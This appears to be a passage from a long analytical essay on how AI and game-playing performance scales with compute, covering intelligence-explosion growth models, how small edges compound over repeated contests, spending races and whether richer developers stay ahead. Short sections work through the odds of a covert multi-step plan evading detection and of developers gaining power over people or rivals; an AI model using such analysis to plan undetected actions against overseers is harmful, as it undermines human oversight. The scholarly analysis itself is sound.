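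Felten's second argument, which holds on either scale, is that chess has a ceiling at perfect play. Suppose a player errs on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves. Felten reckoned that this player would get through about half of all games without a mistake and share the points in those games even against a perfect opponent. The player's expected score would then be at least 25%, which puts the perfect opponent no more than about 200 rating points ahead. Using Kenneth Regan's estimate that perfect play lies near 3,600, Felten predicted in January 2018 that ratings would level off within a few years. In July 2021 the best program had a rating of 3,547, according to Thompson and colleagues, though figures from different rating lists are not exactly comparable. However, this ceiling is specific to chess, and machine design may have a much higher one.

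Thorstad challenges anyone who dislikes the metrics in the five fields to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and he writes that nobody has yet offered a plausible one. Playing strength is such a metric for chess and Go. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year, which means their strength grew by about 24% annually, and Go programs gained 84 points a year, or about 62% annual growth in strength.

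Over the 62 years of the chess data, growth of 24% a year in winning odds compounds to a factor of more than 600,000, which sounds about as strange as Thorstad's 33 million. The factor has a precise meaning, since it gives the last program's odds against the first, at least if the formula holds over so large a gap. But Thorstad also wants to know why an increase of this kind should make a system proportionally better at designing other systems, and winning odds don't explain that.

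Thorstad's argument also has a mathematical gap. He reasons that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, then exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is true if intelligence follows the logarithm of computing power, but not if it follows a power law, even one with an exponent below 1. For example, if computing power doubles every year and skill is computing power raised to the power 0.6, skill multiplies by about 1.5 every year, which is slower but still exponential growth. The chess data fit Thorstad's reasoning on the Elo scale but not on the strength scale.

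The choice of scale also undercuts a comparison that Thompson and colleagues make. Economists usually assume that output rises as a power of each input. The researchers fitted a power law to the Elo ratings and got an exponent of 0.05 for both chess and Go. They contrasted such low figures with the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists estimate for the effect of physical capital on national output. But the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the chess exponent to about 0.03. Playing strength, which has a true zero, gives an exponent of 0.6. On that measure, computing power looks more productive in chess than capital does in the economy, although comparing odds with dollars probably doesn't mean much in either direction.

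The three fields without opponents are better evidence for the skeptics than the two games. A weather forecaster has no rival, so greater accuracy doesn't translate into better odds of winning, and people who use forecasts care about the size of the error itself. On the fitted line, cutting the three-day error from 3°F to 2°F would take about a thousand times the computing power, so returns do diminish on a scale that matters to users. But the measures in all three fields are bounded. An error cannot fall below zero and a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gains would have to shrink eventually however capable the systems became.

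### From playing well to designing well

None of the five fields measures how good a system is at improving AI. Thorstad makes a similar point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. Chalmers cited Turing, who helped invent the computer when the average person could not have. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing machines. This objection to Chalmers is fair, but it applies equally to an argument that uses chess ratings to draw a conclusion about how fast machines could design machines.

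Some of Thorstad's critics therefore avoid measuring intelligence altogether. One reader, commenting on a forum summary of his paper, agreed that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to support a tight argument, but thought the better argument concerns how much research AI systems can do. If AI research lowers the cost of each researcher-year of AI labor far enough and fast enough, total research effort could grow explosively even while each doubling of intelligence gets harder. Researcher-years also have a true zero and an obvious unit, which Elo ratings lack.

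The old dispute now includes the question of how much research a given amount of computing power can produce. Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote a 2025 reply to Thorstad and other skeptics, and a forum post announcing it, *rebooting the singularity*, drew an exchange on this question. A critic pointed out that language models need exponentially more computation for linear gains in accuracy, so doubling the computation should not double the research. The paper's co-author answered that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks in parallel instead of doing one task more accurately. The critic accepted that a few copies of a talented engineer might increase output in proportion, but thought that the copies in a company made up entirely of them would share the same blind spots.

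Each seems right about a different kind of work. Ten copies can run ten independent experiments at once, but they may be no better than one copy at thinking of the experiment that matters. We can't tell from chess ratings how much of AI research is of each kind.

Yudkowsky accepts that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program linear gains in search depth and Elo, but he points to other cases that look quite different. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before. Intel put exponentially growing effort into its chips, but the chips also improved exponentially, and faster than the effort grew. He concludes that no single law governs the returns to thinking, and that it is a mistake to choose one curve as the model for AI. For chess, he would prefer a model that separates computing power from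 the time engineers spend on the program, and that accounts for how the engineers' ability affects the result.

The chess charts don't show the ability of the programs' human designers, who did not get much smarter or faster between 1957 and 2019. Yudkowsky uses Moore's Law to illustrate why this matters. If human engineers need 18 months to double the speed of computers, then engineers who themselves run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, reaching infinite speed after 36 months. He doesn't believe the calculation literally, but he argues that a trend produced by designers of constant ability is a poor guide to what happens when the designers improve as well.

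### Felten's growth model on both scales

Felten's version of the feedback loop does let the designers improve. In the Princeton CITP post on chess ratings he supposed that a machine of intelligence I improves itself at a speed proportional to log(I):

speed of improvement = log(I)

Over a long time T, intelligence then grows roughly as T × log(T). Without the feedback, it would grow in proportion to T, so under this rule self-improvement adds only the slowly rising factor log(T). Felten called the result "barely more than linear".

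The logarithm comes from reading chess skill on the Elo scale. On the strength scale, the same chess data follow a power of computing power, and the matching rule is

speed of improvement = I^α

Here α is the power that links a designer's intelligence to its speed of improvement, by analogy with the compute exponent. If α is below 1, intelligence grows as a polynomial, eventually in proportion to T^(1/(1−α)). Using the value of 0.6 from the chess data for α gives T^2.5. If α equals 1, growth is exponential. If α is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date, which in practice means that the model breaks down before then.

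The following table shows how long a machine would take to multiply its starting intelligence. Every version starts at the same speed, and one unit of time is how long the first doubling would take if the speed never changed. (The 1 in the first rule provides the common starting speed and does not affect the T × log(T) shape.)

| Speed of improvement | Time to 10 times | Time to 1,000 times | Time to 1,000,000 times |
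|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + log(I) | 3.8 | 149 | about 73,000 |
| I^0.6 | 3.8 | 37 | 625 |
| I | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| I^1.25 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The first two rules both come from the same chess data, and intelligence takes equally long to increase tenfold under either. Observing that first tenfold improvement would therefore barely help show which rule applies, even though the times for a millionfold increase differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

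Changing the scale is not enough by itself to support the idea of an explosion. With α at 0.6, absolute improvement keeps speeding up, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. An explosion needs an exponent above 1. Jones's slope for the training compute of Hex programs implies an exponent of 1.25, so exponents of that size occur in games, but Hex is no better a guide to machine design than chess is. Felten's conclusion depends on how design ability grows with intelligence, and chess ratings are not evidence of that on either scale.

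Changing the scale used to measure intelligence can also change how we classify its growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises this objection to talk of exponential growth, which becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date remains explosive on that scale, because the logarithm also goes to infinity on that date. The third row of the table could therefore count as either exponential or linear growth, while the fourth would be explosive on both scales.

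The power law is also only one possibility among many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lets the speed of improvement be any function of capability. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the times needed for all the successive small gains add up to a finite total. If the speed is I × log(I), where I is capability, that total is infinite, so capability never reaches infinity at a finite date even though it grows much faster than exponentially. No power law produces this kind of growth, since powers above 1 lead to infinity at a finite date and powers up to 1 give exponential growth at most.

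Ord also describes how economists have tried to model design ability without a scale for intelligence. They measure the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computation. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. One parameter, λ, reflects how much extra researchers speed up progress when they work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. Another, β, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency then grows at a speed proportional to its current level raised to the power 1 + λ − β, so the model predicts an explosion if λ is greater than β. Thorstad's argument that good ideas run out is in effect a claim that β is large, which has to be tested with evidence on research productivity.

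Even an exponent above 1 may not be enough for capability to reach infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that an AI system needs some time to design, train and test its successor. If that takes at least a month, however capable the system is, only a finite number of generations can fit before any given date. Capability might rise enormously from one generation to the next, but it would not become infinite by then unless the time per generation also shrank toward zero.

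## How an edge compounds over repeated contests

In a game without draws, a program that gains 70 rating points per doubling of compute wins about 60% of the time against a copy of itself with half the compute. This modest gain fits the "diminishing returns we see in chess" that Felten described for Princeton CITP. But many rivals meet repeatedly, and luck tends to even out over a long series, so a small edge in each contest can decide the overall outcome. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that skeptics overlook how small advantages can "accumulate to become crushing ones".

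### Winning most of many contests

In the simplest series, the number of contests is fixed and whoever wins more of them wins overall. This fits rivalries in which results add up and no single loss is fatal, such as two firms bidding for many similar contracts. The following table shows how often a side with twice its rival's compute wins the majority, if the contests are independent.

| Contests in the series | 30 points per doubling | 70 points per doubling | 150 points per doubling |
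|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 58% | 68% | 84% |
| 25 | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| 101 | 81% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At 70 points per doubling, the stronger side expects to win about 60 or 61 of the 101 contests. Luck typically shifts that total by about five either way, so the stronger side rarely wins 50 or fewer. The expected margin grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. If the edge is half as large, it therefore takes about four times as many contests to be equally reliable. At 30 points per doubling, a side with twice the compute needs about 550 contests to win the majority 98% of the time.

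With twice its rival's compute, the stronger side has odds of about 45 to 1 of winning the 101-contest series. If each doubling of compute adds 70 points, it would need about 700 times its rival's compute to have the same odds in a single contest.

In Gwern's chess example, world champion Magnus Carlsen had a peak rating of about 2,882, and the program Komodo had a rating of about 3,358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in one game, from which Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This calculation ignores draws by using the expected score as the probability of winning. If some of Carlsen's points came from draws, he would win fewer games, and his chance of winning the match would be even smaller.

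Professional sports show how long a series may have to be for the better team to win reliably when single games are close. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) used betting odds to estimate team strengths in the four major North American leagues. With no home advantage, the better of two randomly chosen teams typically has a 67% chance of winning in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. Each round of baseball's playoffs would have to last about 75 games for the stronger teams to win as reliably as they do in basketball's. The majority formula gives a similar result: a 56% favorite wins a best-of-75 series about 85% of the time, and a 67% favorite wins a best-of-seven about 83% of the time.

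### Playing until one side is broke

Other rivalries have no fixed length. Two companies, for example, may compete for customers until one runs out of money. The standard model is gambler's ruin. Each side starts with some number of stakes of equal size, the loser of each contest gives one stake to the winner, and play continues until one side has none left.

Suppose both sides start with N stakes, and the stronger side wins each contest with probability p and loses it with probability q. It wins overall once it has N more wins than losses. Take any sequence of results that ends this way, and turn every win into a loss and every loss into a win. The new sequence ends with the stronger side broke. Both sequences are equally long, but the original has N more wins, which makes it (p/q)^N times as likely. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio applies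 to the overall chances:

odds of overall victory = (odds in one contest)^N

The odds in one contest are the compute ratio raised to the power α, which gives

odds of overall victory = (own compute / rival's compute)^(N × α)

Repeated play thus multiplies the exponent on compute by the number of stakes. The results below are for a program that gains 70 points per doubling of compute.

| Stakes on each side (N) | Exponent (N × α) | Odds with twice the compute | Compute factor for 10 to 1 |
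|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 to 1 | 52 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 to 1 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 7.5 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 56 to 1 | 1.5 |

With ten stakes, doubling compute improves the odds as much as multiplying it by 1,024 does in a single game. The exponent exceeds 1 with only two stakes, so each extra unit of compute then adds more to the odds than the one before. The rating curve remains a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the skeptical conclusion no longer follows from it. A ten-stake match with this edge is not especially long, lasting about 49 contests on average.

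Draws make the effect larger. If no stake changes hands after a draw, draws only delay the result, which depends on the ratio of wins to losses. A player who scores 60% by winning 35 games in a hundred, drawing 50 and losing 15 has 2.3 wins for every loss. That player's odds of winning a ten-stake match are about 4,800 to 1.

Real competitors rarely start with equal reserves. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the general formula by considering one contest at a time. A player with i stakes will have i + 1 after a win and i − 1 after a loss, so

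chance with i stakes = p × (chance with i + 1) + q × (chance with i − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each additional stake raises the chance of overall victory by q/p times as much as the previous stake did. Adding up these steps, for a player who holds i of the T stakes in play, gives

chance of overall victory = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^T)

When the opponent has unlimited reserves, the denominator becomes 1 and the result is the player's chance of never going broke. At 70 points per doubling, a player with twice the opponent's compute has about a 33% chance of surviving with one stake, 87% with five, and 98% with ten. Reserves have diminishing returns, as the first stake adds 33 percentage points to the chance of survival and the fifth adds fewer than 7.

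Large reserves are a poor substitute for skill unless the skilled side's own reserves are very small. But without an edge, a player with limited reserves is certain to lose them all eventually against an unlimited opponent, even if every contest is fair.

Casinos depend on this arithmetic. In American roulette, a bet on red wins on 18 of the wheel's 38 pockets. Meyer (2013), in MIT lecture slides, calculates that a gambler who makes $1 bets has less than 1 chance in 37,648 of ever getting $100 ahead, however much money they start with. The casino's odds of winning each bet are only 10 to 9, equivalent to a lead of 18 rating points. A program on the 70-point curve could get that lead with about 20% more compute than its rival.

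### Plans in which every step must succeed

Compounding can also work against the stronger side. A covert operation, for example, may fail if the opponent detects any part of it. Every step in a plan like this has to succeed, so the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

If each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo points, a side with twice its rival's compute has an 82% chance of winning most of 21 contests. Its chance of winning 20 in a row is about 1 in 28,000.

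To have a 90% chance of completing all 20 steps, a side must succeed at each one 99.5% of the time, or at odds of about 189 to 1. If each doubling of compute adds 70 points, that requires about 8,000 times the rival's compute, compared with 44 times for a 90% chance in a single contest. At 150 points per doubling, the 20 steps require about 67 times the rival's compute and the single contest about 6 times. The slope matters even more over 20 steps than in a single contest because each step requires such high odds.

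Doubling the number of steps in a plan roughly doubles the odds of success required at each step. If each doubling of compute adds 70 points, doubling the steps multiplies the compute required by 3.3. At that rate, a 40-step plan would take about 27,000 times the rival's compute.

Optimists use the same arithmetic to reach a more encouraging conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, fix the chance of overall success and ask how long a plan can be. If each step succeeds with probability p and the whole plan must succeed with probability s, then

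number of steps = log(s) / log(p)

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* points out that raising accuracy at each step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain but allows a plan ten times as long with the same final accuracy. For reliable systems, the feasible length is nearly proportional to the odds of success at each step, so on the 70-point curve each doubling of compute makes feasible plans about 50% longer. Making one particular 20-step plan reliable takes a lot of compute, but someone who profits from each additional step has no built-in limit on what they can gain from more compute.

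The formula assumes that steps are independent and that nobody can correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on language models. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, when answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error.

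The models also became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Using a larger model did not solve this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not have it. A high score on one step can therefore greatly overstate how far a system will get in a longer task, though this failure was specific to one way of using the models.

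Being able to retry failed steps can matter more than having more compute. If the side with twice the compute can attempt each step up to six times, it has a 92% chance of completing all 20 steps. A side with no compute advantage would have the same chance with eight attempts per step. This assumes that attempts are independent and that a failure carries no penalty and does not warn the rival. A covert plan may not meet these conditions, because a single failed attempt could end it.

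The side trying to stop a plan has a much easier task because it has to succeed only once. A defender with a 1% chance of winning at each step will stop a 20-step plan 18% of the time and a 100-step plan 63% of the time. In computer security the roles are often reversed, because an attacker needs only one way in and the defender has to block them all.

### When an edge stops compounding

The majority and gambler's ruin models both assume that contests are independent. Suppose instead that a side's 60% win rate is an average of 70% against half its opponents and 50% against the other half. If it plays all 101 contests against one opponent picked at random, it almost always wins the series against the first kind, but only half the time against the second. Its overall chance of winning the series is about 75%, compared with 98% if the contests were independent, and a longer series would never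 raise it above 75%. A rating based on games against many opponents cannot rule out such a weakness against one of them.

Dependence between contests can also help the leader. In the economist Rasmusen's model of innovation races, the leader puts in more effort than the follower. An early win then makes later wins more likely, and the lead compounds faster than the simple formulas predict.

An edge compounds less when the rival learns. If the weaker side gradually closes a 70-point gap over 101 contests, perhaps by copying its opponent's methods, the stronger side's chance of winning the majority falls from 98% to about 84%.

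The number of rivals matters too. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) models sports leagues in which the weaker team wins a fixed share of games. In baseball that share is 44%, so the best team would win a majority of 162 games against one weaker opponent about 93% of the time. But in the model it has only a 31% chance of finishing the season with the league's best record. The second-best team is also the favorite against everyone except the best team, so its expected record is nearly as good, and usually one of the other strong teams is lucky enough to finish ahead.

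Whether smaller competitors should join forces depends on the compute exponent, α. In the many-player contest formula that Jia and colleagues describe, each player's chance of winning is their playing strength divided by everyone's combined strength. Suppose a leader has ten units of compute and ten rivals have one unit each. If α is 0.58, the leader wins only 28% of the time, because ten units of compute produce more total strength when split among ten players than when held by one. If α is 1.25, the leader wins 64% of the time. If the rivals pooled their compute, the leader would win exactly 50% of the time in either case. Pooling therefore helps the rivals when α is above 1 and hurts them when it is below 1. This counts a win by any of the ten as a success for all of them, though a rival may not regard another's win as its own.

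An edge compounds less when only a few of the contests in a rivalry matter. If one battle or government contract outweighs all the other contests combined, a side with a 60% chance of winning it has a 60% chance of winning the rivalry, however many smaller contests there are. Luck can also weaken compounding, because it lowers α. If α were 0.058 instead of 0.58, a side with twice the compute would need 100 stakes instead of ten to reach odds of 56 to 1, and the match would last about 4,800 contests instead of 49. The edge would still compound, but the rivalry might end before the effect became noticeable.

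Gambler's ruin also assumes that both sides risk the same amount each time. In the model in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, everyone instead risks the same fraction of their wealth, and the winner takes both stakes. If one player has 200 units, the other has 100 and each risks a tenth, the richer player gains 10 units or loses 20. With an exponent of 0.58, the richer player wins 60% of the time but still loses 2 units on average. With an exponent of 1.25, they win 70% of the time and gain about 1 unit on average. To increase their lead, the richer player therefore has to win often enough to make up for risking more.

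### When the rival spends too

A competitor that falls behind can buy more compute, and because only the ratio of the two sides' compute affects the odds, the leader must spend a fixed multiple of the rival's budget to keep a given edge. At 70 points per doubling of compute, 10 to 1 odds in a single contest require 52 times the rival's spending, so each dollar the rival adds forces the leader to add 52. A rival can therefore make dominance very expensive even if it has no hope of winning most of the contests. The rival loses most of this leverage if the two sides play gambler's ruin with ten stakes each, because the leader then needs only about 1.5 times the rival's spending for the same odds of winning overall.

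Economists study such spending races with the contest success function and treat its exponent as a measure of how decisive effort is. Hirshleifer points out that the Lanchester equations, a classic model of military combat, are the extreme case in which the exponent is infinite and the larger force always wins.

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) identified the assumptions needed to derive this kind of formula. His key axiom is that the odds between two contestants do not depend on what any third contestant does. Jia and colleagues explain that the ratio form also requires the chances to stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same factor, while the difference form requires this when the same amount is added to everyone's effort. Games between two programs cannot test the axiom about third parties, which would fail if, for instance, two weaker competitors cooperated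 against the leader.

To see how much two equal rivals would spend, suppose that they compete for a prize worth V. An extra dollar of spending raises a side's chance of winning by α × p × (1 − p) / spending. Each side keeps adding money until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize. When the sides are equal, p is one half, so

V × α / (4 × spending) = 1

spending by each side = (α / 4) × V

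Each side spends about 15% of the value of the prize at 70 points per doubling, and 31% at 150. Each still wins half the time, so the spending gives neither an advantage, and both would be better off if they agreed to spend less. When α reaches 2, each side spends half the prize to win it half the time, leaving no profit. Above 2 this solution no longer holds, because both sides would lose money. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) described equilibria for that case in which the contestants choose their spending at random.

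Compounding makes this race more wasteful. Suppose the two sides buy their compute once and then play gambler's ruin with three stakes each. At 70 points per doubling, the exponent rises from 0.58 to 1.74, and each side's spending rises from 15% to 44% of the prize. With four stakes, the exponent is above 2. An edge that compounds is worth more to whoever has it, so equal rivals may together spend nearly the whole prize trying to get it.

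If one side can buy compute at half the price, then by the same calculation both sides spend equal amounts of money. The side with cheaper compute gets twice as much of it and wins 60% of single contests if each doubling of compute adds 70 rating points. A lasting edge in a spending race must therefore come from something the rival cannot match by spending the same amount, such as cheaper chips, a better algorithm or a greater need for the prize.

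Total spending also rises as more equal rivals compete. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the solution for any number of contestants when the exponent is 1. Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, or half of it in total, while ten equal rivals together spend 90% of it. But if two contestants each value a prize at $100 million, a third will stay out unless the prize is worth more than $50 million to them.

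Under the ratio form, two rivals never both choose to spend nothing, because if they split the prize equally without spending, either could raise its share from 50% to 100% with the smallest investment. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, since rivals sometimes live in peace and weaker parties sometimes give in. The difference form allows both outcomes. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 and gets 93% of the prize, while the second spends nothing and gets the other 7%.

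He thought that the ratio form suits open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. The difference form suits conflicts where the loser can hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired. A board game is close to an open battlefield, since both players see the whole board and the loser has no refuge. Many commercial and political rivalries are closer to the difference form, so a competitor with far less compute might keep a small share of the prize without trying to match the leader's spending.

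The exponent and the other terms of the formula may also change as the sides spend. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) applies a contest function to AI spending by cyber attackers and defenders, and compares how much an extra unit of investment helps each side. In this model, defenders may start with the advantage, but their own investment makes the attacker's next unit more effective, so their advantage can shrink as they spend more.

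## Whether a richer competitor stays ahead

Spending races can last for years, and one side can often afford to raise its spending faster than the other. Suppose two developers, A and B, start with equal compute and with programs that match one human player. Each program gains 70 rating points per doubling of compute, the game has no draws and no ceiling, and the human never improves. A's compute grows fourfold every year and B's grows twofold.

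| Years | A's win rate against the human | B's win rate against the human | Difference (percentage points) | A's odds against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 9 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 92% | 77% | 15 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 98.3% | 88% | 10 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.97% | 98.3% | 1.7 | 56 to 1 |
| 15 | 99.9994% | 99.8% | 0.2 | about 420 to 1 |

After ten years, A's program is 1,400 points above the human and B's is 700 above. This 700-point lead means that A's program beats B's at odds of 56 to 1, even though B seems to have almost caught up if you look only at games against the human. The difference in their win rates against the human peaks in the third year and then shrinks toward zero, while A's odds against B grow by about 50% every year.

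### The case that the gap closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that developers with little money will eventually come close to the leaders. They compared the best language models with a "meek" model that someone trains on a fixed budget of $1,000. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Loss falls toward a floor of 1.7 as compute grows:

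loss = 1.7 + 1070 / compute^0.155

Better hardware and algorithms help both developers. In this model, hardware improvements let a dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation each year, and algorithmic improvements make each unit 2.8 times as effective. The $1,000 budget therefore buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold annually.

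If both start at $1,000, the gap in loss in the formula peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. At this pace, the leader's spending would reach about $340 million in year ten and more than $100 trillion in year twenty, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The gap closes in the model, but the leader would run out of money long before it disappeared.

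Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Gundlach and colleagues also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Even 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, though a real observer would need more text.

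The date of the peak depends heavily on how quickly loss falls with compute. With an older estimate of 0.057 for the exponent, the gap peaks after about a decade. Changes in spending matter less. If the leader's investment stops growing after five years, the gap in loss hardly changes, because by then extra compute reduces the loss very little.

People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given size falls ninefold a year. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget can soon afford the best model available, and the gap closes. But this happens only if the leader sells or publishes its best model, which a developer seeking an advantage over rivals might not do.

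The paper makes an exception for competitive games, where a player can look for situations that its opponent handles badly. A small difference in skill may then decide who wins, and a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep increasing its lead. In a 2026 paper, Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three people who wrote the earlier paper, develop this exception into a general theory.

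### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues consider any performance measure that changes smoothly and never gets worse as compute increases. They compare two developers who start with the same compute and increase it exponentially at different rates. A measure is "meek" if the performance gap between the developers eventually shrinks to zero, whatever their starting compute and growth rates, and "mighty" otherwise. The gap on a mighty measure doesn't have to widen, as long as it doesn't shrink to zero.

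Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because a score that keeps rising but can't pass some limit must level off. Both developers approach the same score, and the richer one gets close to it sooner. This covers percentage scores and win rates against a fixed opponent. It also covers the loss in the 2025 paper, which falls toward a minimum instead of rising toward a maximum.

Without an upper limit, the answer depends on how fast the measure rises. After t years, A's compute is 4^t times its starting level and B's is 2^t times. If both started with one unit, the base-2 logarithms of their compute are 2t and t. The difference between these logarithms grows every year, but their ratio is always 2. Taking the logarithm again turns the constant ratio into a constant difference:

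log₂(2t) − log₂(t) = 1

On a measure equal to log(log(compute)), A's lead therefore never changes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure closes the gap only if it grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), meaning that the measure divided by log(log(compute)) tends to zero.

The reason is easiest to see on a chart with log(log(compute)) on the horizontal axis. The two developers end up a fixed distance apart on that axis, however long they continue. The performance gap between them depends on how steeply the curve rises over that distance, and it vanishes only if the curve flattens out completely. (The proof assumes that the steepness eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes curves that keep alternating between plateaus and jumps.)

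Very few unbounded measures grow slowly enough to close the gap. Even log₂(log₂(compute)) grows too fast, although raising it by one point requires squaring the compute, for example from a million units to a trillion, or from a trillion to a trillion trillion. The square root of log(log(compute)) would be slow enough, but it is hard to think of a practical use for it.

A log-linear rating rises far faster than the dividing line. In the example, A gains 140 points a year and B gains 70, so A's lead grows by 70 points a year without limit. Playing strength is also mighty, but the win rate against the human is meek, even though it is calculated from the same ratings.

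A's win rate against B is also bounded, but it climbs toward 100% instead of settling at 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only measures that depend on one developer's compute, and this win rate depends on both developers' compute. "Win rates are meek" is therefore true only when the opponent stays the same.

Whether the gap in the 2025 paper closes or widens also depends on whether one cares about the difference in loss or the ratio. After ten years, the meek model's avoidable loss, meaning the part above the floor, is only about 0.09 higher than the leader's, but it is seven times as large. After twenty years the difference is smaller still, but the ratio is about fifty. Fogelson and colleagues note that similar choices arise with test scores and with the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

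The same measures are meek or mighty whether each developer's compute grows exponentially or as a power of time, though the gaps change more slowly in the second case. If A's compute grew as the fourth power of time and B's as the square, A's lead over B would grow by 140 points each time the elapsed time doubled.

If the game itself has a ceiling, however, even the rating gap eventually closes. Suppose perfect play lies 1,000 points above the human and the line stays straight until then. A's program becomes perfect after about seven years, when it leads B's by 500 points and beats it at odds of 18 to 1. B's program then catches up over the next seven years. The gap can also close when the extra compute goes to thinking time. Fogelson and colleagues point to games in which ratings leveled off as programs got more time to think, even though the Elo scale has no maximum.

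### Power over people and power over rivals

Chess has already reached the later rows of the table. Beating Kasparov once took Deep Blue, but Fogelson and colleagues observe that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Owning a large computer instead of a phone gives almost no advantage against human players, though it still helps against an opponent using a phone.

If persuasion or breaking into computer systems followed the same curve, extra compute would soon add little to a developer's power over people who have no AI to help them. After ten years, B's program would succeed 98.3% of the time. The leader's advantage would be small, and many other developers would have nearly as much power over the same people.

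But people can also use AI to defend themselves. Someone who relies on B's program for protection against A's loses 56 to 1, just as B does. A's extra compute therefore helps it little against undefended people, but a great deal against people with the second-best system.

Even against unaided people, the difference between 98.3% and 99.97% can matter when a plan fails at the first mistake. If a plan has 20 independent steps, B completes it 70% of the time and A more than 99% of the time. The chance of completing the plan cannot exceed 100%, so B eventually catches up here too, but it takes longer. After twenty years, B's program is as strong as A's was after ten and can also complete the plan more than 99% of the time.

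Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls on compute can preserve a lasting lead where unbounded performance matters, but only delay a rival where performance is bounded. Some dangers depend on reaching a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Once one developer reaches that level, others will eventually follow, after a delay that is longer for more advanced abilities. B takes ten years to reach the level that A reaches in five, and twenty years to reach the level that A reaches in ten.

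Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period before cheaper models catch up, when regulators can concentrate on a few large developers. Those developers could use that time to work out safety procedures, or to gain power over everyone else.

### Paying for exponential growth

Skeptics are right that steady rating gains eventually take enormous amounts of compute. Ratings can still rise from year to year if the supply of compute doubles at regular intervals, as it did for most of the history of computer chess.

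It is still growing quickly for AI. The table uses growth rates from *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research organization Epoch AI updated in November. The last column converts them into yearly gains for a program on the 70-point curve.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Rating points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times | 163 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 127 |
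| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 93 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 40 |

A developer with a fixed budget gains the 40 points a year that come from cheaper computation. A leading developer gains another 123, mostly by spending more. Without that increase in spending, hardware alone would sustain about a quarter of the pace.

The fivefold growth in training compute can't continue indefinitely, because it is faster than the growth in chip sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips.

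Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. He also considers two companies that start with a 20% share of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total.

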